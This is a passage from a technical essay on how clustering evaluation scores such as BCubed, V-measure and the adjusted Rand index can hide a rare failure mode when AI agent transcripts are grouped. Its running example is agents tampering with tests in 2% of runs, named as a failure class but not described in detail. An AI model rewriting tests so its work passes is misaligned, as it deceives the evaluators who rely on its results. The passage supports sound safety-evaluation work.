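Each class's score is its highest F with any cluster, and the final score is the average of these values weighted by class size. In Grouping 1, the ordinary class gets 1,400/1,420 = 0.986, the reported failures get 1, and the tampering class gets 40/740 = 0.054. The tampering value is rightly very low, but it has a weight of only 0.02, so the average is still 0.971.

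In Grouping 3 the tampering class is matched with Cluster B, which is the wrong cluster, at least from an analyst's point of view. Cluster A has 14 of the 20 runs and gives F = 28/734 = 0.038. Cluster B has only six but is much smaller, so its F is slightly higher, at 12/306 = 0.039. The overall score is again 0.971.

The measure also uses only the best match for each class. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, call this the "problem of matching" and show pairs of groupings that get the same F-measure although one is clearly tidier. Grouping 2 can be changed to give a worse case. If cluster B, which has half of the ordinary completions, is split into 350 clusters of one transcript each, the best match for the ordinary class is still cluster A. The score therefore stays at 0.767, but the analyst has 349 more clusters to look at.

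Strehl adds that this F-measure favours coarse groupings and that random groupings don't tend to score 0. The worked example supports this, since putting all 1,000 transcripts in one cluster scores 0.700 and putting each in its own cluster scores 0.006.

### BCubed

BCubed avoids matching clusters to classes. In *Entity-Based Cross-Document Coreferencing Using the Vector Space Model* (1998), Bagga and Baldwin used it to score a program that sorted newspaper articles by the person they were about. Their 197 *New York Times* articles mentioned 35 different John Smiths, 24 of whom appeared in only one article. They imagined a reader who has found one article about the right man and wants to see the others. How useful the clustering is to this reader depends on the article he starts from, so they computed precision and recall for every article and averaged them.

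For a transcript of class *i* in cluster *j*,

precision = n_ij / size of cluster *j*,

recall = n_ij / size of class *i*.

The count n_ij includes the transcript itself, so a transcript alone in its cluster has a precision of 1.

Take one of the tampering runs in Grouping 1. Its cluster has 720 members, of which 20 are tampering runs, so its precision is 20/720 = 0.028. All 20 members of its class are there, so its recall is 20/20 = 1. The low precision reflects the 700 ordinary completions that an analyst would have to sort through to find the other cases. An ordinary completion in the same cluster has a precision of 700/720 = 0.972, and a reported failure has a precision of 1. The average is

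(700 × 0.972 + 280 × 1 + 20 × 0.028) / 1,000 = 0.961.

Recall is 1 for every transcript in this grouping. The harmonic mean of the two averages, BCubed F, is 0.980.

Averaging over items removes the quadratic effect of class size that dominates pair counts. In Grouping 3, 14 tampering runs have a recall of 0.7 and six have a recall of 0.3, so the class average drops from 1 to 0.58. This lowers overall BCubed recall by only 0.0084, but that is 28 times the drop in pair recall for the same error.

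Bagga and Baldwin designed BCubed to replace a score from the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of competitions in text analysis. The older score counted the links needed to join the members of each group. If a program puts all 197 articles in one cluster, 162 of the 196 links needed are consistent with the correct answer, so precision is 83%. BCubed gives the same useless output a precision of 23%.

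Bagga and Baldwin also objected that the older score can penalise two unequal errors equally, which matters for rare failures. Their example has 12 items in classes of five, two and five. One program merges the class of two with a class of five, and another merges the two classes of five. The older score gives both a precision of 90%. Bagga and Baldwin argue that the second error does more damage for certain tasks because it joins more items that should be apart, and BCubed gives the two programs 76% and 58%. They intended the penalty to be smaller when a small class is absorbed. This is reasonable for browsing news, since few readers will land on the small class. But if the small class is test tampering, absorbing it is the mistake an evaluator most wants to avoid.

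The choice affects only the weights given to the per-item scores. Baldwin, Morton and colleagues, in *Description of the UPenn CAMP System as Used for Coreference*, recommend weighting items equally when every item matters, and weighting whole groups equally when users search for documents. With the second scheme, the two precisions in the example are 79.6% and 75%.

### Homogeneity, completeness and V-measure

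Rosenberg and Hirschberg use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If you draw a transcript at random, the uncertainty about its class is

H(class) = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

where p_i is the prevalence of class *i*. It is 0 when there is only one class and highest when all classes are equally common. For the worked example it is 0.684. Now suppose someone tells you which cluster the transcript is in. The uncertainty that remains, averaged over all transcripts, is the conditional entropy H(class | cluster). Homogeneity is the share of the original uncertainty that the clusters remove:

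h = 1 − H(class | cluster) / H(class).

In Grouping 1, cluster B contains only reported failures, so its entropy is 0. Cluster A has an entropy of 0.127 and holds 72% of the transcripts, so the conditional entropy is 0.72 × 0.127 = 0.091 and homogeneity is 1 − 0.091/0.684 = 0.866.

This loss is much larger than the 0.020 drop in purity. Entropy gives rare classes more weight than their prevalence because rare events are more surprising. The tampering class has 2% of the transcripts but contributes 11% of the class entropy.

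Completeness is the same calculation in the other direction:

c = 1 − H(cluster | class) / H(cluster).

Completeness is 1 when all transcripts of the same class are in the same cluster. V-measure is the harmonic mean of homogeneity and completeness, and Grouping 1 scores 2 × 0.866 × 1/1.866 = 0.928.

V-measure is the same thing as one common form of normalised mutual information (NMI). Mutual information, I, is the amount by which knowing the cluster lowers the uncertainty about the class, H(class) − H(class | cluster). It has the same value if class and cluster change places. So h = I/H(class) and c = I/H(cluster), and their harmonic mean is

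V = 2I / (H(class) + H(cluster)).

This is mutual information divided by the mean of the two entropies, which is how Stanford NLP defines NMI. The two measures are therefore equal, so reporting both in a table adds no evidence.

Other versions of NMI use different denominators. Strehl divides by the entropies that the classes and clusters would have if they were all equal in size. He notes that even the best grouping then scores below 1 unless the classes are balanced. For the 1,000 transcripts, a perfect grouping would score 0.623.

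V-measure has no correction for chance, so comparing its scores across data sets with different numbers of items, classes or clusters can mislead, although Rosenberg and Hirschberg argue that such comparisons are valid. Suppose 1,000 transcripts belong to 100 classes of ten, and a program gives each transcript its own cluster. Homogeneity is 1 and completeness is ln 100/ln 1,000 = 2/3, so V-measure is 0.80 even though the program grouped nothing. For the same clustering, BCubed F is 0.18 and the adjusted Rand index is 0.

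Fränti describes an algorithm that misplaced 18 of the 100 clusters in an artificial data set and still had an NMI of 0.96. He attributes the high score to a known bias when there are many clusters. Analysts who label behaviour with dozens of failure modes are working in the range where this bias is worst.

Rosenberg and Hirschberg also tried their measure on 1,884 news reports that people had sorted into 12 topics. They ran k-means with different numbers of clusters, and V-measure was highest at 35, almost three times the number of topics. They don't consider a large number of clusters a fault as long as homogeneity improves and completeness holds steady. That roughly suits someone looking for failures, since extra clusters only add reading time. But the smallest topic, science and discovery, made up 1.4% of the reports, or about 26, and the peak in V-measure doesn't show whether those reports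 ended up together.

### How the measures rank the groupings

The last two columns of this table show two useless groupings, one that puts all transcripts in a single cluster and one that puts each transcript in its own cluster.

| | Grouping 1 (merged) | Grouping 2 (isolated, ordinary class split) | Grouping 3 (scattered) | One cluster | One per transcript |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Purity | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.700 | 1.000 |
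| Inverse purity | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| Class-to-cluster F | 0.971 | 0.767 | 0.971 | 0.700 | 0.006 |
| BCubed precision | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.569 | 1.000 |
| BCubed recall | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| BCubed F | 0.980 | 0.788 | 0.976 | 0.725 | 0.006 |
| Homogeneity | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Completeness | 1.000 | 0.585 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.099 |
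| V-measure | 0.928 | 0.738 | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.180 |

BCubed F and V-measure correctly rank merging above scattering, whereas the pair-counting measures ranked scattering higher. However, they still rank Grouping 2 last by a wide margin. Purity, BCubed precision and homogeneity rank Grouping 2 first with a perfect score, but they give the same score to the grouping with 1,000 clusters.

BCubed F also gives a high score, 0.725, for putting every item in a single cluster, so Grouping 2's score of 0.788 doesn't mean it is 79% right. V-measure is better here because a single cluster always scores 0.

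Both combined scores allow the evaluator to favour one half over the other. The weighted V-measure is

V_β = (1 + β)hc / (βh + c),

and values of β below 1 favour homogeneity. With β = 0.2, the three groupings score 0.886, 0.894 and 0.875, which is finally the order an analyst looking for tampering would choose. BCubed F gives the same order only if precision has more than 93% of the weight.

The order still depends on how finely the algorithm divides the ordinary runs. If Grouping 2 had ten clusters of 70 ordinary completions instead of two clusters of 350, it would isolate the tampering just as well, but its weighted V-measure would fall to 0.718. An evaluator can always find some weight that ranks the preferred grouping first, so the choice of weight is convincing only if the evaluator makes it before computing the scores.

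### Four constraints on a good measure

Amigó and colleagues wanted a more principled way to choose between measures. They wrote down four constraints, each of which describes two groupings of the same items and requires the better one to get a strictly higher score. Small examples show what each constraint involves:

- *Homogeneity.* There are two classes of five transcripts. Three of each class have their own cluster, and the remaining two of each share a cluster of four. Dividing the shared cluster by class should raise the score.
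- *Completeness.* A class of seven is spread over clusters of four, two and one, and a class of three has its own cluster. Joining the clusters of two and one should raise the score.
- *Rag bag.* One cluster has four transcripts of the same class. Another has four transcripts that are each the only member of their class. A ninth transcript, also one of a kind, has to go somewhere. It should do less harm in the mixed cluster, or "rag bag", than in the clean one.
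- *Cluster size versus quantity.* There is one class of five and four classes of two. Removing one transcript from the class of five should cost less than breaking up all four pairs.

The table gives the scores for the worse and the better grouping in each example.

| | Homogeneity | Completeness | Rag bag | Size versus quantity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Purity | 0.800 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.556 → 0.556 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
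| Inverse purity | 0.600 → 0.600 | 0.700 → 0.700 | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.692 → 0.923 |
| Class-to-cluster F | 0.750 → 0.750 | 0.809 → 0.809 | 0.610 → 0.630 | 0.795 → 0.957 |
| Pair F1 | 0.500 → 0.571 | 0.588 → 0.667 | 0.545 → 0.545 | 0.833 → 0.833 |
| V-measure | 0.467 → 0.673 | 0.646 → 0.719 | 0.606 → 0.606 | 0.877 → 0.940 |
| BCubed F | 0.630 → 0.684 | 0.750 → 0.793 | 0.657 → 0.714 | 0.818 → 0.934 |

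Only BCubed F rises in all four columns, and Amigó and colleagues prove that it always will. Purity, inverse purity and the class-to-cluster F-measure all miss the completeness improvement, because they count a class only in clusters where it dominates or in the cluster that matches it best. The pair-counting measures fail on size versus quantity because removing one transcript from a class of five breaks four pairs, as many as splitting four classes of two.

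V-measure fails only the rag bag constraint. Adding a one-of-a-kind transcript to a cluster of four increases the total uncertainty by the same amount whether the cluster was clean or mixed. Amigó and colleagues show that every entropy-based measure fails this constraint.

They write that no measure based on matching clusters to classes satisfies the rag bag constraint, but in the table the class-to-cluster F-measure, computed from their formula, scores the better grouping higher. Algebra shows that this holds for any clusters of two or more transcripts arranged in this way. The harmonic mean of purity and inverse purity, which people also call an F-measure, is the same for both groupings, as they claim.

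Amigó and colleagues also checked whether people share these intuitions. They took Spanish news reports on six topics, such as the war in Chechnya, and made five pairs of groupings to test each constraint. Eight volunteers saw only the headlines and judged which grouping in each pair was better. Of the 40 judgements per constraint, 37 agreed with homogeneity, 36 with completeness, 38 with the rag bag and all 40 with size versus quantity.

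This is good evidence about how people like to see news sorted. The volunteers weren't looking for anything, and no headline was more important than another. According to the paper, some of the constraints may not hold for a particular task, and another measure may then be the better choice.

For safety work, homogeneity is desirable. Completeness matters less, since splitting a class hides nothing. The constraint on size versus quantity is helpful because rare failure modes are small classes, and a measure that satisfies it will penalise their fragmentation. But it covers only fragmentation. None of the four constraints requires a measure to penalise the absorption of a small class more than the mixing of two large ones, and BCubed penalises it less.

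### The miscellaneous cluster

The rag bag constraint distinguishes BCubed from the other measures, and whether it suits safety work depends on who reads the miscellaneous cluster. In a variant of the worked example, 40 of the reported failures are instead one-off oddities, such as a crashed terminal or an agent that switched languages halfway through. The algorithm puts these 40 in a miscellaneous cluster. BCubed F is 0.959 if it puts the 20 tampering runs with the 700 ordinary completions and 0.973 if it puts them with the oddities.

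An analyst who reads ten random transcripts from each cluster would also prefer the clustering that BCubed scores higher. The analyst has a 99% chance of seeing at least one case of tampering if those cases are in the miscellaneous cluster of 60, and about a 25% chance if they are in the ordinary cluster. The argument is even stronger for a failure that has occurred only once, because no algorithm can give it a meaningful cluster. Ten random transcripts have about a 24% chance of including it if it is grouped with 40 oddities, and a 1.4% chance if it is grouped with 700 ordinary completions.

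But people often treat the miscellaneous cluster as leftovers. A naming model that reads five unrelated transcripts will probably produce a vague title, and an analyst with 50 clusters will start with the ones that have a clear theme. If nobody opens the miscellaneous cluster, the tampering runs are harder to find there than among the ordinary completions, which someone may sample. The BCubed score would still improve. Amigó and colleagues meant items that "cannot be grouped with other items", but 20 runs that share a failure mode can be grouped with each other, so an algorithm that leaves them in the rag bag has missed a group.

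The items that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned, 46% of the failed attempts in *OmicsBench*, are also a rag bag. The scores depend on how the evaluator treats these items. If the 60 transcripts in the example count as one cluster, BCubed F is 0.973 and purity is 0.960. If each counts as its own cluster, BCubed F rises to 0.990 and purity to 1.000, although the algorithm has not connected any more of the 20 tampering runs. Evaluators should state which convention they used and how many transcripts were left over. In this example, the 60 leftover transcripts are also few enough to read in full.

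## Why losing a rare failure mode barely changes the score

Grouping 1 put all 20 cases of test tampering in with the ordinary completions, yet its adjusted Rand index was 0.942 and its BCubed F was 0.980. Even the worst grouping of those 20 transcripts could not have lowered these scores much further, because a class's prevalence limits its effect on them.

### The prevalence limit

Suppose a class has prevalence *e* and the algorithm groups all other items correctly. Only pairs that include at least one member of the class can then be wrong. Two randomly chosen items both fall outside the class with probability (1 − e)², so the share of pairs that involve the class is

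1 − (1 − e)² = 2e − e².

Losing a rare failure mode can lower the Rand index by no more than the share of pairs that include one of its runs. In the worked example, 19,790 of the 499,500 pairs include a tampering run, which is just under 4%.

No grouping reaches the limit, because a tampering run can share a cluster with the ordinary completions or with the reported failures, but not with both while those two classes remain apart. The largest loss comes from merging the rare class into the biggest other class. If that class makes up a share *q* of the items, the Rand index falls by 2*eq*, or 2.8 points out of 100 in Grouping 1.

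Purity can fall by at most *e*, but BCubed precision can fall by almost 2*e* because both the rare runs and the runs they join lose precision. In Grouping 1, the 20 tampering runs lose 0.972 each, a total of 19.4. The 700 ordinary completions they join lose 0.028 each, which also adds up to 19.4.

The table gives the limits for three prevalences. The last four columns give the scores when an algorithm merges the rare class into the ordinary completions and makes no other error. The scores assume a large set of transcripts, of which 70% are ordinary completions and the rest, apart from the rare class, are reported failures.

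| Prevalence | Limit on pairs affected | Limit on purity lost | Rand index | ARI | BCubed F | V-measure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 3.96% | 0.020 | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.928 |
| 0.5% | 1.00% | 0.005 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

These figures depend on the failure mode's share of the transcripts, not on its number of cases. An evaluator with 100,000 transcripts could lose 100 cases of tampering, enough for a detailed study, and still report an ARI of 0.997.

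In this example, about 49% of all pairs would disagree by chance, so the ARI drops roughly twice as much as the Rand index. This drop is still small compared with ordinary differences between algorithms. For example, the two news-clustering algorithms that Gösgens and colleagues compared differed by 0.021 on the ARI, which is more than the ARI drops when a clustering loses a failure mode with a prevalence of 0.5%.

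With these class sizes, a grouping that lost a failure mode with a prevalence of 3.5% but was otherwise perfect would get an ARI of 0.90. A reader who sees only that score can't rule out such a loss.

A small error in the ordinary class can lower the ARI just as much. Suppose an algorithm isolates the tampering runs perfectly but also splits 21 of the 700 ordinary completions into a separate cluster. This separates 21 × 679 = 14,259 pairs that belong together, slightly more than the 14,000 pairs that Grouping 1 wrongly joins. The resulting ARI is 0.942, the same as Grouping 1's to three decimal places. Yet the redundant cluster only wastes a few minutes of the analyst's time, whereas Grouping 1 hides every case of tampering.

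### Pair scores as weighted averages

Warrens and van der Hoef explain the low weight of small classes by taking the pair scores apart. They define a recall for each reference class, the share of its own pairs that the grouping keeps together:

w_i = (sum over clusters of n_ij(n_ij − 1)/2) / (n_i(n_i − 1)/2),

where n_i is the size of class *i*. Overall pair recall is the average of these values, with each class weighted by the number of pairs it contains. That number grows with the square of the class size, so a class twice as large as another gets about four times the weight.

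| Reference class | Share of items | Weight in pair recall | Recall in Grouping 1 | Recall in Grouping 2 | Recall in Grouping 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary completion | 70% | 86.2% | 1.000 | 0.499 | 1.000 |
| Reported failure | 28% | 13.8% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Test tampering | 2% | 0.07% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.558 |
| All pairs | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 0.569 | 0.9997 |

The ordinary class is 35 times as large as the tampering class and has nearly 1,290 times its weight in overall pair recall. Even if no two tampering runs shared a cluster, recall would fall by only 0.0007.

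Per-class recall shows the scattering in Grouping 3, where the value for tampering drops to 0.558. It does not show the merger in Grouping 1, because the 20 tampering runs stay together within a cluster of 720. Someone reading the Grouping 1 column would conclude that the algorithm had handled tampering perfectly.

The merger shows up only in the measures computed for clusters. Warrens and van der Hoef define a cluster's precision as the share of its pairs that belong to the same class. In Grouping 1, this is 0.946 for the 720-item cluster and 1 for the cluster of reported failures. The 0.946 doesn't show what went wrong, because it would be the same if the 20 misplaced items came from the large class of reported failures, which would be a much less serious mistake.

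The *E. coli* proteins show both effects in real data. One class consists of five outer membrane lipoproteins, and k-means put all five in a cluster with 18 members of a larger class and two other proteins. The small class therefore has a recall of 1.00 even though it has no cluster of its own. The precision of that cluster is only 0.54, but the cluster is the smallest of the four and contributes about 2% of the weight in overall precision. Two other classes have two proteins each. K-means separated both pairs, so their recall is 0, yet overall recall is 0.88. Warrens and van der Hoef describe the values for the five smallest classes as "basically immaterial" to the result.

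Chance correction does not remove this weighting. The adjusted recall of the tampering class in Grouping 1 is still 1, and the adjusted precision of the 720-item cluster is 0.875. Warrens and van der Hoef write the ARI as an average of all such adjusted values, each weighted by its number of pairs. That formula is exact only if the reference and the grouping put the same number of pairs together. For Grouping 2 it would give 0.594, but the correct value is 0.532. The exact formula multiplies the weight of every class by one constant and the weight of every cluster by another, so the weight of a small class relative to a large one stays the same.

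### Why entropy gives rare classes more weight

V-measure changed more than the ARI when Grouping 1 lost the tampering class. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (Gates, 2025) traces the difference to how each family of measures treats the cells of the contingency table.

He starts from the table one would expect if class and cluster were unrelated. If class *i* has a share p_i of the items and cluster *j* has a share p_j, their cell should contain a share p_i p_j. The departure from this is

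δ_ij = p_ij − p_i p_j,

where p_ij is the share of items actually in the cell. When the departures are small, mutual information is approximately

½ × the sum over cells of δ_ij² / (p_i p_j).

For a large set of items, the Rand index equals its chance level plus

4 × the sum of p_i p_j δ_ij + 2 × the sum of δ_ij².

Mutual information divides each squared departure by the cell's expected size, so a departure of a given size counts for more in a cell that should be nearly empty. The Rand index does not divide the squared departures, and its other term multiplies each departure by the cell's expected size, which gives large cells even more weight.

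In Grouping 2, the tampering cell has an expected share of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 and an actual share of 0.02, so its departure is 0.0196 and the square of that is 0.00038. The cell for reported failures has an expected share of 0.078 and an actual share of 0.28, so its squared departure is 0.041, about 106 times as large. When each squared departure is divided by its expected share, the tampering cell has the higher value, 0.96 against 0.52.

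This exaggerates the weight of the rare class. The approximation holds only when departures are small relative to the expected shares, and the tampering cell has 50 times as many items as expected. Gates warns that the approximation breaks down for cells with small expected shares. The exact contribution of a cell to mutual information is p_ij ln(p_ij / p_i p_j), which gives 0.078 for tampering and 0.356 for the reported failures. The larger class therefore counts 4.6 times as much, although it has 14 times as many members. Mutual information gives the small class far more relative weight than pair counting does, but the contribution of a perfectly recovered class, e ln(1/e), still shrinks towards 0 as the class gets rarer.

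### Three tables with the same ARI

Gates built three contingency tables to show how much information pair counts discard. Each compares a reference with a grouping of the same 100 items. The reference classes, called X, Y and Z here, always contain 60, 20 and 20 items respectively, as do clusters 1, 2 and 3.

| | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Members of X in cluster 1 (of 60) | 49 | 46 | 40 |
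| Members of Y in cluster 2 (of 20) | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| Members of Z in cluster 3 (of 20) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Rand index | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| ARI | 0.342 | 0.342 | 0.342 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.218 | 0.386 | 0.598 |

In every table, 1,350 pairs share both a class and a cluster, so every pair-counting measure gives the groupings the same score. NMI, which equals V-measure here, almost triples. Gates attributes the increase to agreement being more concentrated in specific cells. In Table A the small classes are spread over all three clusters, while in Table C cluster 2 contains only class Y.

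The higher NMI reflects an improvement only for class Y. In Table C, the algorithm has merged all 20 members of Z into cluster 1 with 40 members of X. In Table A, 12 of them shared a cluster and made up 60% of it. If Z is the failure mode that matters, the evaluator should prefer Table A, even though it has the lowest NMI of the three. Entropy-based measures respond to small classes in general, but they cannot give priority to a particular one.

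Gates also tested clusters of very unequal size. He divided 1,000 items into one cluster of 800 and two of 100, then made altered versions by swapping items between clusters. When he swapped items between the two small clusters, mutual information dropped quickly but the ARI changed only modestly. When he swapped items between a small cluster and the large one, all the measures fell much more sharply.

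If the two small clusters exchange 50 items in each direction, they become completely mixed, and knowing which cluster an item is in no longer helps an analyst tell which of the two classes it belongs to. The ARI is still 0.955, while NMI is 0.783. If a small cluster exchanges 50 items with the large one instead, the ARI is 0.643 and NMI is 0.599. The same number of items move in both cases, but the second exchange lowers the ARI about eight times as much as the first, and lowers NMI less than twice as much.

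In failure analysis, the exchange between small clusters might mean confusing test tampering with false claims that a test had run. An evaluator who wants to count these two failures separately would get useless counts, even though the grouping's ARI is above 0.95.

### The three groupings side by side

The next table gives the main scores for the worked example. An analyst looking for tampering would rank Grouping 2 first, Grouping 1 second and Grouping 3 last. The final column divides the penalty for splitting the ordinary class (Grouping 2) by the penalty for merging the tampering class (Grouping 1), where each penalty is the distance from a perfect score of 1.

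| Measure | Grouping 1 (merged) | Grouping 2 (isolated, ordinary class split) | Grouping 3 (scattered) | Order, best first | Splitting penalty / merging penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Rand index | 0.972 | 0.755 | 0.977 | 3, 1, 2 | 8.8 |
| Pair F1 | 0.976 | 0.725 | 0.980 | 3, 1, 2 | 11.4 |
| ARI | 0.942 | 0.532 | 0.953 | 3, 1, 2 | 8.1 |
| Purity | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2, then 1 and 3 tied | 0 |
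| Class-to-cluster F | 0.971 | 0.767 | 0.971 | 1, 3, 2 | 8.1 |
| BCubed F | 0.980 | 0.788 | 0.976 | 1, 3, 2 | 10.7 |
| V-measure | 0.928 | 0.738 | 0.914 | 1, 3, 2 | 3.7 |

Every measure here except purity gives a higher score to losing the rare class than to splitting the common one. Splitting separates each of the 700 ordinary completions from half of its companions, and no weighting by items or pairs can make 20 misplaced runs outweigh that. The ratio of the split's penalty to the merger's is higher for BCubed than for the ARI, even though BCubed gives small classes more weight than pair counting does. Apart from purity, V-measure has the lowest ratio, but its penalty for the harmless split is still almost four times its penalty for the merger. Purity avoids the problem only because splitting a class never lowers it.

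This becomes a practical problem when evaluators use a score to choose settings such as the number of clusters. If they keep the setting with the highest ARI, BCubed F or V-measure, they will choose Grouping 1 over Grouping 2. That discards the only grouping of the three that isolates the tampering, and the high score would seem to justify the choice.

The prevalence limit also explains why the ARI penalises scattering a rare class less than merging it into a large one. Separating the members of a rare class from one another misclassifies at most about e² of all pairs, or 0.04% for a class of 2%. Joining them to a large class misclassifies up to 2eq, or 2.8%. Almost any change that moves tampering runs out of the biggest cluster therefore improves the score, wherever they go. If the algorithm gave each of the 20 tampering runs its own cluster, the ARI would be 0.999 and BCubed F 0.990.

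Such a result could be worse for an analyst than Grouping 1. Twenty clusters of one look like noise. A system that drops very small clusters, as Clio normally does, would remove the tampering from the results even though the grouping had an almost perfect ARI.

### Is the ARI robust to unequal cluster sizes?

Some authors recommend the ARI for this kind of data. *Riemannian Optimization on Relaxed Indicator Matrix Manifold* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "robust to differences in cluster sizes". The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) calls it more reliable than the Rand index when classes are unbalanced. But Fränti warns that with unbalanced clusters the ARI mainly reflects agreement on the biggest ones.

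The disagreement goes away once we separate the chance baseline from the weight each class gets in the score. The ARI is robust in the sense that its chance correction keeps random groupings at 0 on average, even when their clusters are very unequal in size. But the correction uses only the row and column totals of the contingency table, so, as Gates points out, the baseline contains no information about which items match. After the baseline is subtracted, the score still depends on a single count of shared pairs, and large classes supply most of them.

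Warrens and van der Hoef demonstrate this with two artificial tables of 56 items. Both have two classes of 20 and two classes of eight, and the clusters have the same sizes. In the first table, the grouping recovers the large classes perfectly but splits each small class evenly between two clusters, and the ARI is 0.90. In the second, it recovers the small classes perfectly but splits each large class evenly between two clusters, and the ARI is 0.36. A large class is only two and a half times the size of a small one, but it contains 190 pairs of items, compared with 28.

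BCubed F also scores the first table higher, at 0.857 against 0.643, as does V-measure, at 0.847 against 0.617. These gaps are less than half as wide as the ARI's, but they are still large because most of the items are in the large classes.

The 2025 survey makes a related criticism of the Fowlkes-Mallows index, that it may stay high even if small clusters are wrongly assigned. This is correct, but it also applies to the ARI. In the first of these tables, where the small classes are completely mixed up, Fowlkes-Mallows is 0.93 and the ARI is 0.90. The ARI's chance correction makes little difference because both indices use the same count of shared pairs.

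Yuan and colleagues did not test their statement under demanding conditions. Their clustering method keeps the size of every cluster within set bounds, which stayed between 0.4 and 2 times the average across their eight data sets. They were comparing algorithms on images and waveforms with no rare class to find, so the property made little difference to their results.

### What else the reference contains

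The ARI can detect the loss of a rare class when the data contain little other class structure to recover. The next table shows the same error in four sets of 1,000 transcripts. Each set has 20 tampering runs, which the algorithm merges with the largest other class, or with one of the largest if several are tied. It makes no other mistake.

| | 20 other classes of 49 | Other classes of 700 and 280 | Other classes of 930 and 50 | One other class of 980 |
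|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rand index | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.961 |
| ARI | 0.979 | 0.942 | 0.816 | 0.000 |
| Purity | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| BCubed F | 0.986 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| V-measure | 0.993 | 0.928 | 0.804 | 0.000 |

In the last column, merging the tampering class puts everything in one cluster, so the ARI and V-measure are 0, while purity and BCubed F barely change. With 20 other classes, all the measures stay high, and V-measure falls less than the ARI because the rare class accounts for only a small part of the total uncertainty about an item's class.

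This helps explain why researchers who work with two classes trust the ARI. *Ensemble of Unsupervised Deep Learning for Clustering Imbalanced Tabular Data* (Das, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares eight clustering methods on 16 two-class data sets with class ratios from 1:1.1 to 1:13.4. It describes the ARI as widely used for imbalanced class distributions. It also reports accuracy, the share of items that match their class after the best one-to-one pairing of clusters and classes. A method that put everything in one cluster would have an accuracy of 0.93 on the most unbalanced data set, but an ARI of 0.

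On the most unbalanced data sets, one of the eight methods in their comparison had the highest accuracy but the lowest NMI and the second-lowest ARI. A method that merged much of the smaller class into the larger one could produce this pattern. But the comparison can't establish the cause, because the scores are averages over only two data sets, rescaled so that the best method on each gets 1.

Failure analysis rarely involves just two classes. If evaluators label ordinary completions, several kinds of open failure and a dozen other behaviours, their data will resemble the first two columns of the table. They could compute the ARI against a reference with only two classes, tampering and everything else, but a method that correctly separated the other behaviours would then get a low score for doing so.

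### The case for letting large classes dominate

A score for the whole grouping should arguably reflect how the algorithm treated most of the items. Fränti accepts that large clusters dominate when every item counts equally, and considers this fine if equal treatment of items is the aim. Counting every cluster equally requires a different normalisation. For a map of what people use agents for, such as the one in *TraceDance*, weighting each session equally is sensible. An error that affects 20 sessions in 1,000 would not change the map much.

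However, pair counting doesn't treat items equally. A tampering run belongs to 19 pairs within its class, while an ordinary completion belongs to 699, so the ordinary completion has about 37 times the weight in pair recall. Fränti's argument supports purity, accuracy or BCubed better than the ARI. Gates gives a different reason for using pair counting, that it suits coarse agreement among large, relatively homogeneous clusters. He suggests entropy-based measures for finding small but systematic patterns.

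Weighting by items or pairs, which favours large classes, also keeps the total score stable. Scores for very small classes are unreliable because a single item can change them completely. Each of the two smallest classes in the *E. coli* data contains just one pair of proteins, so its recall can only be 0 or 1. If a failure mode has three known cases and one is mislabelled, that one mistake would change the total a lot under a measure that gave the failure mode the same weight as the ordinary completions.

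These arguments justify using the ARI and BCubed to describe overall agreement, but not treating a high value as evidence that the grouping preserved every class. *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (2025) makes the general point that an external measure is a specific criterion based on its own assumptions about the problem, not an absolute measure of quality. In the search for failures, the assumption that importance grows with frequency is usually wrong. An agent that rewrites its tests in 2% of runs may be unfit for use even if it behaves well in the other 98%.

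### Conditions for concealment

A high score is most likely to hide the loss of a failure mode under the following conditions:

- **The failure mode is rare as a share of the items.** Collecting more transcripts in the same proportions therefore doesn't help.
- **The grouping handles the other classes well, and there are several of them.** This condition matters for the ARI and V-measure, while purity and BCubed F conceal the loss even when there is only one other class.
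- **The lost cases end up where they disturb few pairs.** For the ARI, a small cluster hides them better than a large one. If tampering merges with another failure mode of 20 runs, in a set that also has classes of 700 and 260, only 400 pairs are wrong and the ARI is 0.998. The analyst would at least find a cluster of 40 failures, half of them tampering.
- **The score counts splitting as an error.** The harmless division of a common class can then cost more than the loss of the rare one.
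- **The evaluator compares candidates that also differ in how they treat ordinary runs.** A comparison of two otherwise identical groupings would reveal the loss as a small drop, but real algorithms rarely differ in only one respect.

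## Measures that show what happened to a rare failure mode

Overall scores give large classes most of the weight, so an evaluator who cares about a small class has to score it separately or change the weights. Many methods for doing this come from single-cell biology, in which researchers measure gene activity in thousands of individual cells and cluster the cells to find cell types. Some important cell types make up less than 1% of a sample and can end up in a large cluster of other cells, as test tampering can with other behaviours.

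### Scores for a single class

The simplest remedy is to report precision, recall and F1 for the class in the cluster where its F1 is highest. This F1 is the class-to-cluster F-measure before averaging over classes.

| Test tampering | Grouping 1 (merged) | Grouping 2 (isolated) | Grouping 3 (scattered) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best cluster | A | D | B |
| Precision | 20/720 = 0.028 | 20/20 = 1.000 | 6/286 = 0.021 |
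| Recall | 20/20 = 1.000 | 20/20 = 1.000 | 6/20 = 0.300 |
| Best-cluster F1 | 0.054 | 1.000 | 0.039 |

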